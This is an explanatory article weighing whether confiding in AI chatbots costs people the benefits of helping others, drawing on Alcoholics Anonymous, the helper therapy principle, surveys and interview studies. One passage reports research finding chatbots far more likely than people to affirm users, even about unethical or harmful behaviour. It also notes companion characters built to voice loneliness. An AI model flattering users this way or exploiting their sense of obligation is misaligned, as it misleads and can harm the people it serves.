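# Whether AI Support Displaces the Benefits of Helping Each Other

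## What mutual aid, reciprocal help and AI confidants are

In a mutual aid group, people with the same problem help one another without professionals in charge. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) is the best known, and people with drug addictions, gambling problems and chronic illnesses have formed similar groups. Members have long held that helping others is a large part of what keeps them well. In the past few years, many people have also begun to take their troubles to chatbots, which offer support at any hour but don't need any in return. Some observers think these people miss half of what a group would have given them, while others think the loss is small, or that people who had no group to go to lose nothing.

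### How Alcoholics Anonymous works

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) began with two Americans who had drinking problems, William Wilson ("Bill W.") and Robert Smith ("Dr. Bob"), who met in Akron, Ohio, in May 1935. Both had ties to the Oxford Group, a Christian revival movement whose members examined their faults, made amends and tried to give without expecting reward. *Alcoholics Anonymous-Related Helping and the Helper Therapy Principle* (Pagano, Post and Johnson, 2011) traces AA's emphasis on service to that movement. While the two men were developing their programme, Wilson persuaded Smith that service was missing from Smith's recovery. By AA's account, Smith took it up and stayed sober until his death in 1950. AA left the Oxford Group in 1939 because the founders wanted a nondenominational programme, but it kept the emphasis on service.

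An AA group is a set of people who want to stop drinking and meet regularly, often once a week, in person or online. A member chairs. Someone may tell the story of their drinking and how they stopped, and then others speak in turn, usually giving only a first name. Nobody diagnoses anyone or charges a fee, though members put money in a basket to cover the room and the coffee.

Between meetings, much of the help comes from sponsors. A sponsor is an experienced member who guides a newer one, one to one, through the twelve steps, AA's programme of self-examination, amends and spiritual practice. The newer member can also phone their sponsor when they want a drink. Sponsors are unpaid, and either person can end the arrangement. Most sponsors have a sponsor of their own, and newer members may start to sponsor someone else once they have been sober for a good while.

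The twelfth step turns this habit into an obligation. Members who have had "a spiritual awakening" through the earlier steps try "to carry this message to alcoholics" and to live by the same principles in the rest of their lives. Pagano and colleagues count many acts as AA helping, including putting away the chairs after a meeting, giving money, holding a formal post such as public outreach, and telling one's own story to another sufferer. AA's founding text, which members call the Big Book, describes helping as a daily practice, since a kind act "once in a while isn't enough". It also warns that people who try to take on all of another person's troubles are soon overwhelmed themselves.

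Smith gave four reasons for helping other alcoholics. It was a duty, it was a pleasure, it paid a debt to the man who had taken the time to help him, and each time he did it he took out "a little more insurance" against a slip. He paid that debt by helping the next drinker rather than the man he owed. AA teaches members to expect nothing in return from the person they help, not even affection, so any benefit to the helper has to come from the act of helping or from the wider group.

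### The helper therapy principle

The advice to help yourself by helping others is older than AA. *Helping Yourself to Recovery*, from Chestnut Health Systems, traces its use in addiction recovery back more than 250 years, to early Native American recovery circles and the mutual aid societies of European settlers. Doctors used a similar approach in American asylums from the 1830s on, where, according to Pagano and colleagues, patients with "melancholy" baled hay, milked cows and painted barns for the good of the other residents.

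The sociologist Frank Riessman gave the idea its academic name in his 1965 article "The 'Helper' Therapy Principle", published in the journal *Social Work*. He had observed AA and other self-help groups that had adopted its twelve steps, and concluded that helping often did more for the helper than for the person being helped. The helper therapy principle is the claim that helpers often gain at least as much as the people they help. The helper benefit is that gain, whether in health, mood or sobriety. Later writers have attributed it to a sense of meaning, a feeling of worth or a role among other people.

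Riessman's evidence came from observing groups, so it could not show whether helping causes recovery. The people who help most in an AA group may be the ones who were already doing well, which would make helping only a sign of recovery. Researchers call this possibility selection. Pagano and colleagues report that alcoholics who helped others were more likely to stay sober, but that difference alone cannot rule out selection either.

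The principle also combines a weaker claim, that giving help benefits the giver, with a stronger one, that the giver benefits more than the receiver. A study that compares members who help with members who don't can support the weaker claim but not the stronger one, because it doesn't measure how much the receivers benefited. The worry about chatbots depends only on the weaker claim. If giving help provides a benefit that people can't easily get another way, someone who only receives help misses that benefit, regardless of whether givers or receivers benefit more.

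Whether AI support displaces the benefit of helping also depends on whom a person has to help to get it. Pagano and colleagues define the principle in terms of "a shared malady," as when an alcoholic helps another alcoholic or a person with chronic pain helps another. They leave open whether helping a relative would bring as much benefit, or whether finding a fellow alcoholic a job would bring as much as working through the steps with them. If any kind of help works, a person who confides in a chatbot at night can still look after a grandchild or coach a football team and lose very little of the benefit. If the other person must have the same problem, there are far fewer places to find the benefit, and a mutual aid group is the obvious one.

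### Receiving, giving and exchanging help

Studies of "social support" often don't distinguish between receiving support, giving it and exchanging it. You receive support when somebody listens to you, advises you or drives you to hospital, and you give it when you do such things for somebody else. Reciprocal help passes both ways between people over time, and the exchange is balanced when each person gives about as much as they receive.

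Suppose Ana and Joyce are both five weeks sober and go to the same recovery meeting. On a bad night Ana phones Joyce, who keeps her talking until the urge to drink passes. Ana has received support and Joyce has given it. If Ana is always the one who calls for help, she may feel grateful and also a little ashamed, and Joyce may feel useful or worn out. A researcher who asked only whether each woman had a friend in recovery would not learn who gave support or how it affected them. If Joyce later struggles and phones Ana for help, each woman will have both given and received support.

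If Ana turns to a chatbot instead of Joyce, her bad night may go just as well, and perhaps better, since the chatbot is available at any hour. But nobody will call on Saturday needing Ana's help, and Joyce, who would have sat up with her, won't know she had a bad night.

Help can be reciprocal across a group even when it is one-sided within a pair. In Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a sponsor gives far more to a newer member than they get back. But the sponsor still calls a sponsor of their own, and over several years the newer member becomes a sponsor too, so almost everyone both gives and receives help. A researcher who looked only at pairs would therefore undercount the reciprocity in AA. One who looked only at attendance could not separate giving help from receiving it, because a person listens, speaks, gets comfort and stacks chairs at the same meeting.

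In one-directional support, one side always receives help and the other needs nothing back. Professional therapy is designed to come close to this, but a chatbot fits the definition better, because the client pays the therapist, who also has a life outside the sessions.

### AI confidants

An AI confidant is any chatbot to which a person brings personal troubles. Some are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which sell a relationship with a character that has a name and a personality. *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (Gallagher, 2025) describes them as platforms that provide companionship and social relationships through conversations that feel personal. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, which are built for tasks like writing and looking things up, but which people also confide in about matters such as a divorce.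 *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (The Express Tribune, 2025) includes both kinds in its account of where teenagers look for companionship and emotional support. A law or survey question that covered only companion apps would miss people who confide in general assistants.

Both kinds of product are available at any hour, reply as fully to the fifth account of a quarrel as to the first, and spare the user the worry of picking a bad moment. A human confidant would find this hard to match. Ashleigh Golden, a clinical psychologist quoted in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026), compares the experience to the safety of telling a stranger, but with a feeling of being deeply understood and no risk of being seen.

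AI confidants also tend to agree with the user. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Stanford researchers compared replies from 11 leading language models with replies from people. The Next Web reports that the models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user, and did so even when the user described unethical or harmful behaviour. An AA sponsor's job is to help an alcoholic get sober, which Wilson wrote required throwing out "self-justification, self-pity and anger". A confidant that readily takes the user's side may be poor help with that.

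An ordinary assistant also has no troubles of its own, such as a relapse or a lonely weekend, so the support runs one way. Developers can change this on the surface by designing a companion character to produce messages about being lonely or having missed the user, who may then feel that they are looking after it.

### How many people confide in chatbots

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and published the results in June. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, mostly for practical purposes (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information, compared with 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

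Age makes a large difference, as Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) makes plain:

| Age group | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | Ever use chatbots for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

These shares are of all adults in each age group, even those who never use chatbots. They include anyone who has *ever* done it, whether once after a break-up or every night.

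A larger survey of younger people came out in November 2026. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital asked people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their friendships, online and off. As Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

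Gallup's 33% is nearly five times the 7% that Pew found for companionship among Americans under 30, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Pew's respondents are all American, and young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI of any in the Gallup study. The sampling methods also differ. Gallup's partners interviewed 15,925 people between 28 May and 21 August, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a report on the news site FingerLakes1.com. In 14 of the 16 countries they used non-random online samples, which may over-represent people who spend a lot of time online. The terms are broad too. "Companion" can mean a Replika character someone has talked to for two years or an evening's chat with ChatGPT, and Gallup's "advice" could be about a friendship or about which laptop to buy.

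Surveys agree more closely when they ask only about personal troubles. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University found in May 2026 that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, far above Pew's 10%. But the center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that only half of that group, or 13% to 14% of adults, talk through personal problems or feelings with AI. A YouGov poll cited by The Next Web found that 13% of US adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had not told any person. In Australia, YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* (2026) found that 15% of people share personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. Roughly one adult in eight in these countries has therefore used a chatbot as a confidant, as has about one in five Americans under 30.

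The rate among teenagers in the United States is similar or slightly lower. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites Pew data in which 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and a survey by The Rithm Project, a nonprofit that works on human connection, in which 18% use AI for personal and relational support. Some surveys elsewhere have found much higher rates. *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), reports that 46% of people aged 16 to 24 use AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health. BACP represents therapists, who have an interest in the result, and its question prompted respondents to think of the human alternative. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries.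 *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), from Crossmap News, reports that more than a third of them had an AI companion, and that most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, and the most likely to think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 49% of those under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt and 23% said they do more to help, compared with 39% and 19% of all adults (Pew Research Center, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

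## The case that AI support displaces reciprocal help

The psychologist Clay Routledge, in *I've spent 25 years studying loneliness* (2026), grants that AI is always available and can make a person feel heard for a while. But Routledge objects that AI offers company only as something to receive, while a good social life depends just as much on what people do for others, which is why a person can feel lonely even among people who are kind to them. Routledge argues that people feel most fulfilled when they believe they matter to somebody, and "chatbots don't need us. They can't make our lives matter."

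Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) reports a talk in which the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle warned against turning to chatbots to ease loneliness, because intimacy and empathy develop in face-to-face conversation. Popular Science's *Researchers worry about AI turning humans into jerks* reports that AI safety researchers fear more advanced chatbots could make people feel less need to talk to one another.

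Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (*Community, Work & Family*), call for research on four possible harms. The one closest to the worry about reciprocal help is that chatbots may provide the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one, so that users socialise less. Users may also think less of other humans by comparison, carry cold or abusive habits from chatbots over to people, or lose social skills they no longer practise.

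### The four steps

Taken together, these worries form an argument with four steps:

| Step | Claim | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giving help benefits the giver. | "What studies of mutual aid groups show about people who give help" and "What happens when people are assigned to help others" |
| 2 | A relationship with an AI does not supply that benefit. | "Whether an AI relationship can supply what giving help supplies" |
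| 3 | Conversations with AI take the place of exchanges with people. | "Whether AI support takes the place of support from people" |
| 4 | The people who would have been asked lose their chance to help. | "What happens to the people who would have been asked for help" |

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, if giving help does nothing for the giver, someone who only receives help loses nothing by not giving it. And if people turn to chatbots only when they would otherwise have talked to nobody, their friends haven't lost a chance to help.

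### How giving help might benefit the giver

AA's explanation is that helping others turns attention away from oneself. Pagano and colleagues write that AA regards egocentrism as a root cause of addiction, and that members use the nickname "King Baby" for a drinker who is both touchy and grandiose. The Big Book says that alcoholics must be rid of selfishness "or it kills us". In *The Helper Therapy Principle*, Padfield and Pagano describe service as a daily correction to self-absorbed thinking. Members who are helping another drinker through a crisis aren't dwelling on their own resentments. On this account, an evening with an AI confidant could do a drinker some harm, because the conversation stays on the drinker's own troubles throughout.

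Riessman's 1965 article gave a wider set of explanations, most of which don't depend on AA's view of addiction. Helping may improve the helper's self-image and give them a role that others value. Helpers who serve as role models have reason to affirm that they are well, and people who teach a skill learn it better themselves. Like AA, Riessman thought a person busy with somebody else's problem dwells less on their own. He was less sure that the recipient always benefits.

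Part of the helper's gain may be confidence. Livingstone (1975), in *Nonprofessionals as Psychotherapeutic Agents*, summed up the helper's reasoning as "I must be O.K. if I can help others in need". *Mechanisms underpinning effective peer support* cites a study of abused women in which those who supported others saw their ability to do so as a sign of their own recovery. This gain probably depends on the help going well. *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement* notes that helpers benefit particularly when the other person receives the help well, so a volunteer whose advice keeps failing might lose confidence.

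Riessman also proposed "self-persuasion through persuading others", meaning that people become more committed to a position by arguing for it. Suppose Joyce tells Ana on the phone that the urge to drink will pass if she waits an hour and eats something. Joyce has to put what works into words, and she hears herself say it. *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement* describes a similar process, in which helpers who suggest new ways of seeing a problem may rethink their own problems and strengthen their coping strategies.

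Routledge stresses being needed as the mechanism. A sponsor who gets a call at two in the morning knows that somebody is counting on them. In support, Routledge reports that over 90% of Americans name relationships as a key source of meaning, and that people's most meaningful memories centre on relationships that required them to do things for others. The survey figure is weak evidence, because people may value relationships mainly for the love and company they receive. The finding about memories is more direct evidence.

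Finally, obligations may keep people in touch. A member who has promised to open the hall on Tuesday has a reason to turn up even in a bad week, and will meet the others there. Members of twelve-step groups often describe service as a condition of staying well. In *Narrating the journey of sustained recovery from substance use disorder*, a 78-year-old man says AA taught him that "you can't keep what you got, you got to give it away". *An Exploration of the Psycho-Social Benefits of Providing Sponsorship and Supporting Others* treats sponsoring as a key stage of the sponsor's own recovery programme.

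These mechanisms require different things of the person being helped. Self-persuasion may need only an occasion to give advice, which a chatbot could perhaps provide by asking for some. Being needed is harder to simulate, because somebody must be worse off without the helper. How much a person loses by confiding in a chatbot therefore depends on whether helping benefits the helper at all and, if so, which mechanism produces most of the benefit.

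### Why a chatbot might not supply the benefit

Routledge makes the simplest argument, that a chatbot has no needs for anyone to meet. In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) similarly argue that Replika invites, and sometimes demands, emotional engagement "where reciprocity is structurally impossible", and that this risks dehumanising users.

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that an AI companion's expressions of care commit no one, although its design leads users to expect commitment. When one friend expresses care for another, they make a commitment. If they then deliberately go silent for a month, they break it, and the other friend can justifiably complain. The paper attributes the flaw in AI companionship to the structure of the relationship, so it would remain even if the AI performed care flawlessly.

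That argument is about what users can expect from the AI, but the benefit of helping depends on what the AI can expect from users. The same reasoning seems to apply there too. If the AI can't be let down, a user who stops replying hasn't failed anyone, and the obligations that might hold a friendship together don't form.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that users can feel obliged to care for companion characters that express needs, which makes the displacement argument less clear-cut. Defenders of the argument have to say either that feeling needed is not enough without a real need, or that the feeling fades once users remember that nothing depends on them.

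### Why people might seem like hard work

An AI could take the place of people simply by using up time. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that time with a companion will be time away from other people unless developers design companions to support human relationships. Human conversation may have been shrinking anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes how the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer calculated the number of words people speak in a day and found it so much lower than 15 years before that she suspected a mistake. A decline over that period must have begun before today's chatbots existed, so it isn't evidence that they caused it, though they may add to it.

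Another argument is that support from an AI with no needs changes how people feel about each other's needs. A friend who listens to you talk about your bad week will probably want to talk about their own, and may be tired or busy, or may disagree with you. Most people accept this as a normal part of friendship. Someone who spends an hour each night with an AI that asks for nothing can come to see all this as an extra burden, even though the friend is no more demanding than before. Lena Slachmuijlder, in *When AI Never Says No*, calls what these systems offer "care without counter-needs" and regards it as a structural flaw.

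The ease of AI support could also remove the motive to contact other people. *Against frictionless AI* argues that difficulty, and the frustration that often comes with it, helps people learn and gives their lives meaning. It lists "the loneliness that connects us" among the things AI may take away. Loneliness pushes people to phone someone, and a person who has already felt some relief from a chatbot may not bother.

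Anxious people also risk using AI to avoid asking others for help. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* compares asking people for help with asking AI, and borrows the idea of a "safety behaviour" from cognitive behavioural therapy. This is something a person does to avoid a feared situation. The relief makes them more likely to do it again, but avoiding the situation keeps them from finding out that it was bearable. The paper's example is a learner who turns to an AI to avoid an instructor's criticism. Similarly, a person who always takes their troubles to a chatbot for fear of being a nuisance may never discover that their friends don't mind.

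Some experimental evidence suggests that habits formed with AI carry over to people. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this "norm leakage" and predict that it may affect how much reciprocity people expect from one another. They describe experiments in which 1,261 participants interacted with GPT-4, some believing it was an AI and others believing it was a human called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and judging someone's work harshly is different from being impatient with a friend's troubles. Gu and colleagues say that most of the evidence is short-term and that some users may instead practise patience with AI.

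### What young adults with AI partners said

The most direct accounts come from *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026), an interview study of 16 people who had formed a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. The researchers, both at the University of Washington, recruited them through Reddit, the Chinese platform RedNote, Discord communities and direct messages. Ten were still in the relationship. Some used companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The interviews lasted just over an hour on average, and 12 participants also annotated screenshots of important moments in their chats.

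Many participants valued the AI because talking to it did not burden other people. One 21-year-old student said that after talking to her companion, "I don't have to feel like I bothered anybody". A 23-year-old woman with depression and anxiety said that her friends preferred her cheerful and that nobody should have to carry her negative emotions. An 18-year-old man called his relationship with his companion mostly one-sided and said he "did not really ask how she felt".

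Several also described effects on their relationships. A 23-year-old woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend and now went to the AI first for emotional support. Another participant had stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her nights texting her companion until she fell asleep. A 22-year-old man found himself wanting a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic.

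Chen and Hiniker suggest that repeated exposure to a one-sided relationship may make the mutual demands of human relationships feel more burdensome over time. Their clearest case is the student who was glad not to have bothered anybody. She said that after so much validation from the chatbot, she had lost some of her "ability to provide that same comfort" to someone else. If she is right about the cause, the AI affected her ability to give help as well as her wish to ask for it.

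The same student also said her companion had made her more patient with other people's emotions. The woman who had dropped her friends' calls said the AI's pep talks later gave her the confidence to make friends at college. Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall, and only a minority felt less comfortable with people because of it. Chen and Hiniker caution that these are participants' own perceptions, often recalled some time later, and don't establish cause. Such interviews also can't measure how preferences change over weeks of use.

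### The friend nobody calls

When Ana talks to a chatbot about her bad night instead of calling Joyce, she gives up Joyce's help, and Joyce loses a chance to help her. Ana loses chances to help only later, and only if giving and receiving help depend on the same friendship. If Ana stops calling Joyce, Joyce may feel less free to call Ana, and in time neither will know when the other is in trouble.

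Users are least likely to notice the possible loss to the friend who would have helped. Someone who keeps their problems from a friend usually means it as a kindness, and a tired friend may agree. But if helpers do benefit, the friend misses that benefit without knowing it, because they never learn that they might have been called. As a small remedy, the Rithm Project's *Missed Connections* suggests looking back through recent questions to an AI, sending one to some people in your life, and noticing what comes of the exchange besides an answer.

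Whether Joyce loses anything depends on what Ana would have done without the chatbot. The woman who thought nobody should carry her negative emotions might have told her friends nothing anyway, in which case the AI didn't replace anyone. It also depends on how many other people call Joyce. A sponsor with six newcomers may welcome a quiet night, but a member whom only one person ever phones may have no other chance to help that week. Chen and Hiniker interviewed only the users, not their friends.

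## The case that AI support fills gaps and little is lost

If Ana would otherwise have phoned nobody, Joyce loses nothing when Ana talks to a chatbot, and Ana gets some comfort. People who think little is lost believe that much AI support is like this. They also point out that help from other people has downsides for both the receiver and the giver, and that an AI could spare them some of these. Some hope that comfort from an AI will give people the confidence to approach others.

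### When the alternative was nobody

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who had used a chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Half used ChatGPT and half used Replika. The researchers also interviewed 15 people from each group for 45 to 90 minutes.

Of the 15 Replika users interviewed, 14 named something the app gave them that people could not reliably give. A 40-year-old woman whose disability kept her mostly at home valued a companion that probably wouldn't reject her. A 52-year-old man tried the app on a whim when he was lonely after separating from his wife. About a third of the ChatGPT users also went to it for emotional support, often after an upheaval. One was a 23-year-old who felt isolated in a new city, and another was a father who first asked about his son's chronic illness and later confided in the chatbot.

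Most of the users saw their chatbot as a supplement to people. Nearly all the Replika users said they would prefer a human relationship if circumstances allowed. A 41-year-old woman called her Replika "more like a complement than a competition", though she said she didn't know which she would choose if a future partner made her pick.

Other interviews support the displacement side. A 43-year-old divorced father stopped looking for dates once he had his Replika, which met his needs "without the hassle that the human partner can bring", though he might not have found anyone if he had kept looking. A chatbot can also be partly responsible for a person's isolation. Someone who has confided in an app for two years may have nobody to phone because they stopped phoning people, and will truthfully say that the app fills a gap.

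The sample probably makes chatbots look more harmless than they are. Manoli and colleagues recruited current users, many of them through online groups for fans of each chatbot, so they would have missed anyone who had quit because the chatbot was crowding out their friends. Some users also felt ashamed of the relationship, which gave them a reason to play down its importance.

Some people do have a human alternative. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a conversation about something important. Online forums where people with mental health problems support one another are open day and night, according to *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums*, but *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support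 Forums* describes the evidence that they work as mixed. A post written at 3 a.m. may also get no reply until morning, so a chatbot has a real advantage for someone who needs an answer at that hour.

### What it costs to be helped

Help can be upsetting even from a husband or wife. In *Caregiving from the recipient's perspective*, Newsom and Schulz (1998) studied 276 physically disabled people, mostly in their seventies or older, whose spouses helped them. Nearly 40% felt some distress at the help.

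The psychologists Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna reviewed research on such reactions in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1982. They grouped the existing explanations into four kinds and argued that the threat to self-esteem could tie the others together. On their account, help tells the recipient that somebody cares, but it can also suggest that the recipient is inferior or dependent. When the caring message is stronger, people feel better and think well of the helper. When the other is stronger, they feel worse, resent the help and avoid asking again, though they may also try harder to manage alone. A chatbot removes some of these costs more completely than others:

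| Explanation | What troubles the recipient | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Owing the helper something | Largely gone, since the user has no favour to return |
| Reactance | Feeling less free to do as they like | Mostly gone, since the user can ignore the advice |
| Attribution | Deciding that their own failings are why they need help | Can remain |
| Threat to self-esteem | Looking inferior or dependent | Smaller, since nobody they know is watching, though they may be ashamed of relying on it |

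This may explain why the student in Chen and Hiniker's interviews was so relieved not to have bothered anybody.

Who gives the help also matters. *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient*, an earlier experiment by Fisher and Nadler, varied whether people received aid and whether the person offering it was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered recipients' self-esteem and self-confidence, while aid from a dissimilar person raised them. This is awkward for mutual aid groups, which match people with helpers like themselves, and it seems to favour chatbots, which are very unlike their users. But the experiment measured how people felt about themselves in one situation. It did not test the effect of learning over months, as newcomers to AA do, that the sponsor was once just as helpless and that newcomers become helpers too.

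A study of couples seemed to show that noticing help makes people feel worse. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000), in *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner faced a major professional exam. Supporters recorded many acts of support that the recipients did not. Examinees tended to be more anxious and depressed the day after they noticed emotional support. They tended to be less depressed when their partner reported giving support and they hadn't noticed any. Bolger and colleagues concluded that support is most effective when the recipient doesn't notice it.

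Even if that is right, it is an odd argument for chatbots, because people who type out their troubles to one know they are getting support. The argument works only if the harm comes from knowing that a *person* is helping, and laboratory experiments suggest another cause. Students who had to give an impromptu speech became more distressed when somebody openly advised or reassured them than when they got no help or got it indirectly. The researchers found considerable evidence that open support made the students feel less capable, and no evidence that comparing themselves with the helper hurt them. A chatbot that offers unrequested coping tips could make a user feel less capable in the same way.

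The diary finding also did not recur when members of the same team repeated the study with more than three times as many couples. *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, 2010) followed 312 law graduates preparing for the bar exam. Graduates who noticed emotional support tended to be livelier and less angry that evening, but support their partners reported giving went with worse moods, whether or not the graduates noticed it. Shrout and colleagues wrote that the results led them to "back off" from their earlier message. A later review, *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, still treats invisible support as often the better kind. *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, a study of 67 couples who lived together, found benefits from both kinds and proposed that what matters is whether support responds to the recipient's needs. The evidence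 that noticed help does harm is therefore weaker than it looked in 2000, which also weakens the case for a helper with no feelings to consider.

Those who think AI support displaces mutual help can also reply that people can relieve the discomfort of receiving help by giving some. In the bar exam study, graduates' moods were better on days when they both gave and received support. *Daily Support Equity in Romantic Couples* (2018) followed 80 couples for 35 days and found that people's moods were worst on unequal days, particularly when they had received more than they gave. But people also felt closer and more satisfied with their relationships on those days, so a little indebtedness may be good for a couple.

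However, giving support in return does not help everyone. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Role of Emotional Support Equity in Marital Relationships*, analysed eight days of diaries from 672 married Americans aged 43 to 86. Receiving emotional support from a spouse was associated with slightly worse mood, by about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people over 64, mood was better on days when they also gave support in return. Giving support in return made no clear difference between 47 and 64, and was associated with worse mood below 47. Chen and colleagues note that midlife adults often look after children and ageing parents at the same time, and being asked to give support in return may be too much for someone in that position.

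Mutual aid groups avoid this problem because members don't have to repay the person who helped them, or repay anyone straight away. Smith repaid his debt by helping the next drinker. *Mediating Effects of Emotional Support Reception and Provision* distinguishes balanced exchange from sequential reciprocity, in which people receive first and give later. It also cites a 2021 study in which receiving more emotional support did not significantly reduce depression unless people also gave more.

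On this view, the discomfort of owing something is useful because it can push people to act. In Fisher and Nadler's *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, people who received aid from a well-resourced donor thought less of themselves but tended to do more to help themselves. A chatbot that removes the debt may also remove a reason to help the next person. But a debt can only motivate people who accept help in the first place, so someone too ashamed to ask doesn't get this benefit.

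### What it costs to help

The phone call puts some strain on Joyce too. The best figures on strain come from crisis lines, where volunteers listen to strangers. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies. In one, 54% of volunteers had at some time felt burned out by the work. In another, 77% had symptoms of compassion fatigue, which is exhaustion from exposure to other people's suffering. But a third study found moderate or high emotional exhaustion in only 6%. Only four of the eight surveys in the review used validated measures, and none of the 13 studies followed volunteers over time, so they can't show whether the work caused the strain.

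A larger survey has since covered 422 paid workers and volunteers on 38 crisis lines. The University of Sydney's *One in three crisis support workers experiences psychological distress* (2024) reports that this rate of distress is three times that of the general population. One in five had high compassion fatigue, while a third got high satisfaction from helping. Abusive and repeat callers wore them down, and they found it particularly distressing when a suicidal caller hung up and they never learned what happened.

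Against this, *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing* measured the wellbeing of 110 crisis-line workers in the week before a shift and the week after it. Burnout was low both times, and anxiety and stress were lower after the shift. The workers may have been more anxious and stressed beforehand because they dreaded the shift, but the result doesn't fit the idea that each shift leaves the helper worse off.

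Most crisis-line volunteers are trained listeners who need not share the caller's problem, but peer supporters do share it, which can make the work harder. In *Peer supporters' mental health and emotional wellbeing needs*, peer supporters described intense bonds with the people they supported, distress when those people relapsed, and traumatic accounts that stirred up their own past. One user of an online forum, quoted in *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, avoided getting attached to others there so as not to worry if somebody relapsed and stopped replying. *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* also lists the risks that members' stories will re-traumatise others in the group or trigger self-harm.

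Even researchers who favour the helper therapy principle accept that people can help too much. *Kickbacks from helping others* (2008) reviewed research on AA and similar groups and tentatively concluded that helping benefits the helper. But it warned that "over-helping" can be worse than not helping, and that some help may harm the people who receive it. The Big Book also advises against taking on all of another person's troubles, and in one trial, extra helping left patients worse off.

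If helpers have limited time and energy, an AI that takes the 3 a.m. call may keep them able to help. If Ana talks to the chatbot on Tuesday night, Joyce can sleep and may be rested enough on Saturday to drive Ana to a meeting. This seems most plausible for a sponsor with many newcomers, or for a crisis line whose callers ring several times a day with the same story. None of these studies tested it, and a helper with a free evening might not spend it helping.

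People who argue that AI support displaces mutual help reply that much of the strain comes from working conditions, which organisations can change without taking calls away from volunteers. Willems and colleagues found that supervision, training and support from co-workers were associated with better wellbeing. In the University of Sydney survey, people who worked in a helpline office did better than those who worked from home. Friends and sponsors also avoid some of what troubles crisis volunteers because they can find out how the person is doing, as Joyce will when she sees Ana next week. The forum study found that helpers felt more valued when people thanked them or visibly improved.

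The effect on helpers also depends on which calls the AI takes. If people turn to a chatbot during a craving or a lonely evening and phone a person only in an emergency, helpers will get fewer calls, but a larger share of them will be frightening. Helpers will lose the ordinary conversations that end well, which are probably the ones that make helping rewarding.

### Whether comfort from an AI gives people confidence with others

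The idea of a secure base comes from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. A secure base gives a person enough security to explore, pursue goals and manage on their own, as when a toddler who knows a parent is nearby wanders off to look at the other children. De Freitas distinguishes it from a safe haven, which is someone to turn to for comfort in distress. If an AI confidant could be a secure base, Ana might calm down with its help on Tuesday night and then find the nerve to speak at Wednesday's meeting.

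A disabled woman interviewed by Manoli and colleagues had retreated from the outside world. She wrote a plan for going out in which she could text her Replika if she needed help. A 50-year-old woman said her Replika had eased her anxiety around people and made her more confident in public. Both women were attached to their companions, and their accounts don't show how often such confidence leads to a friendship.

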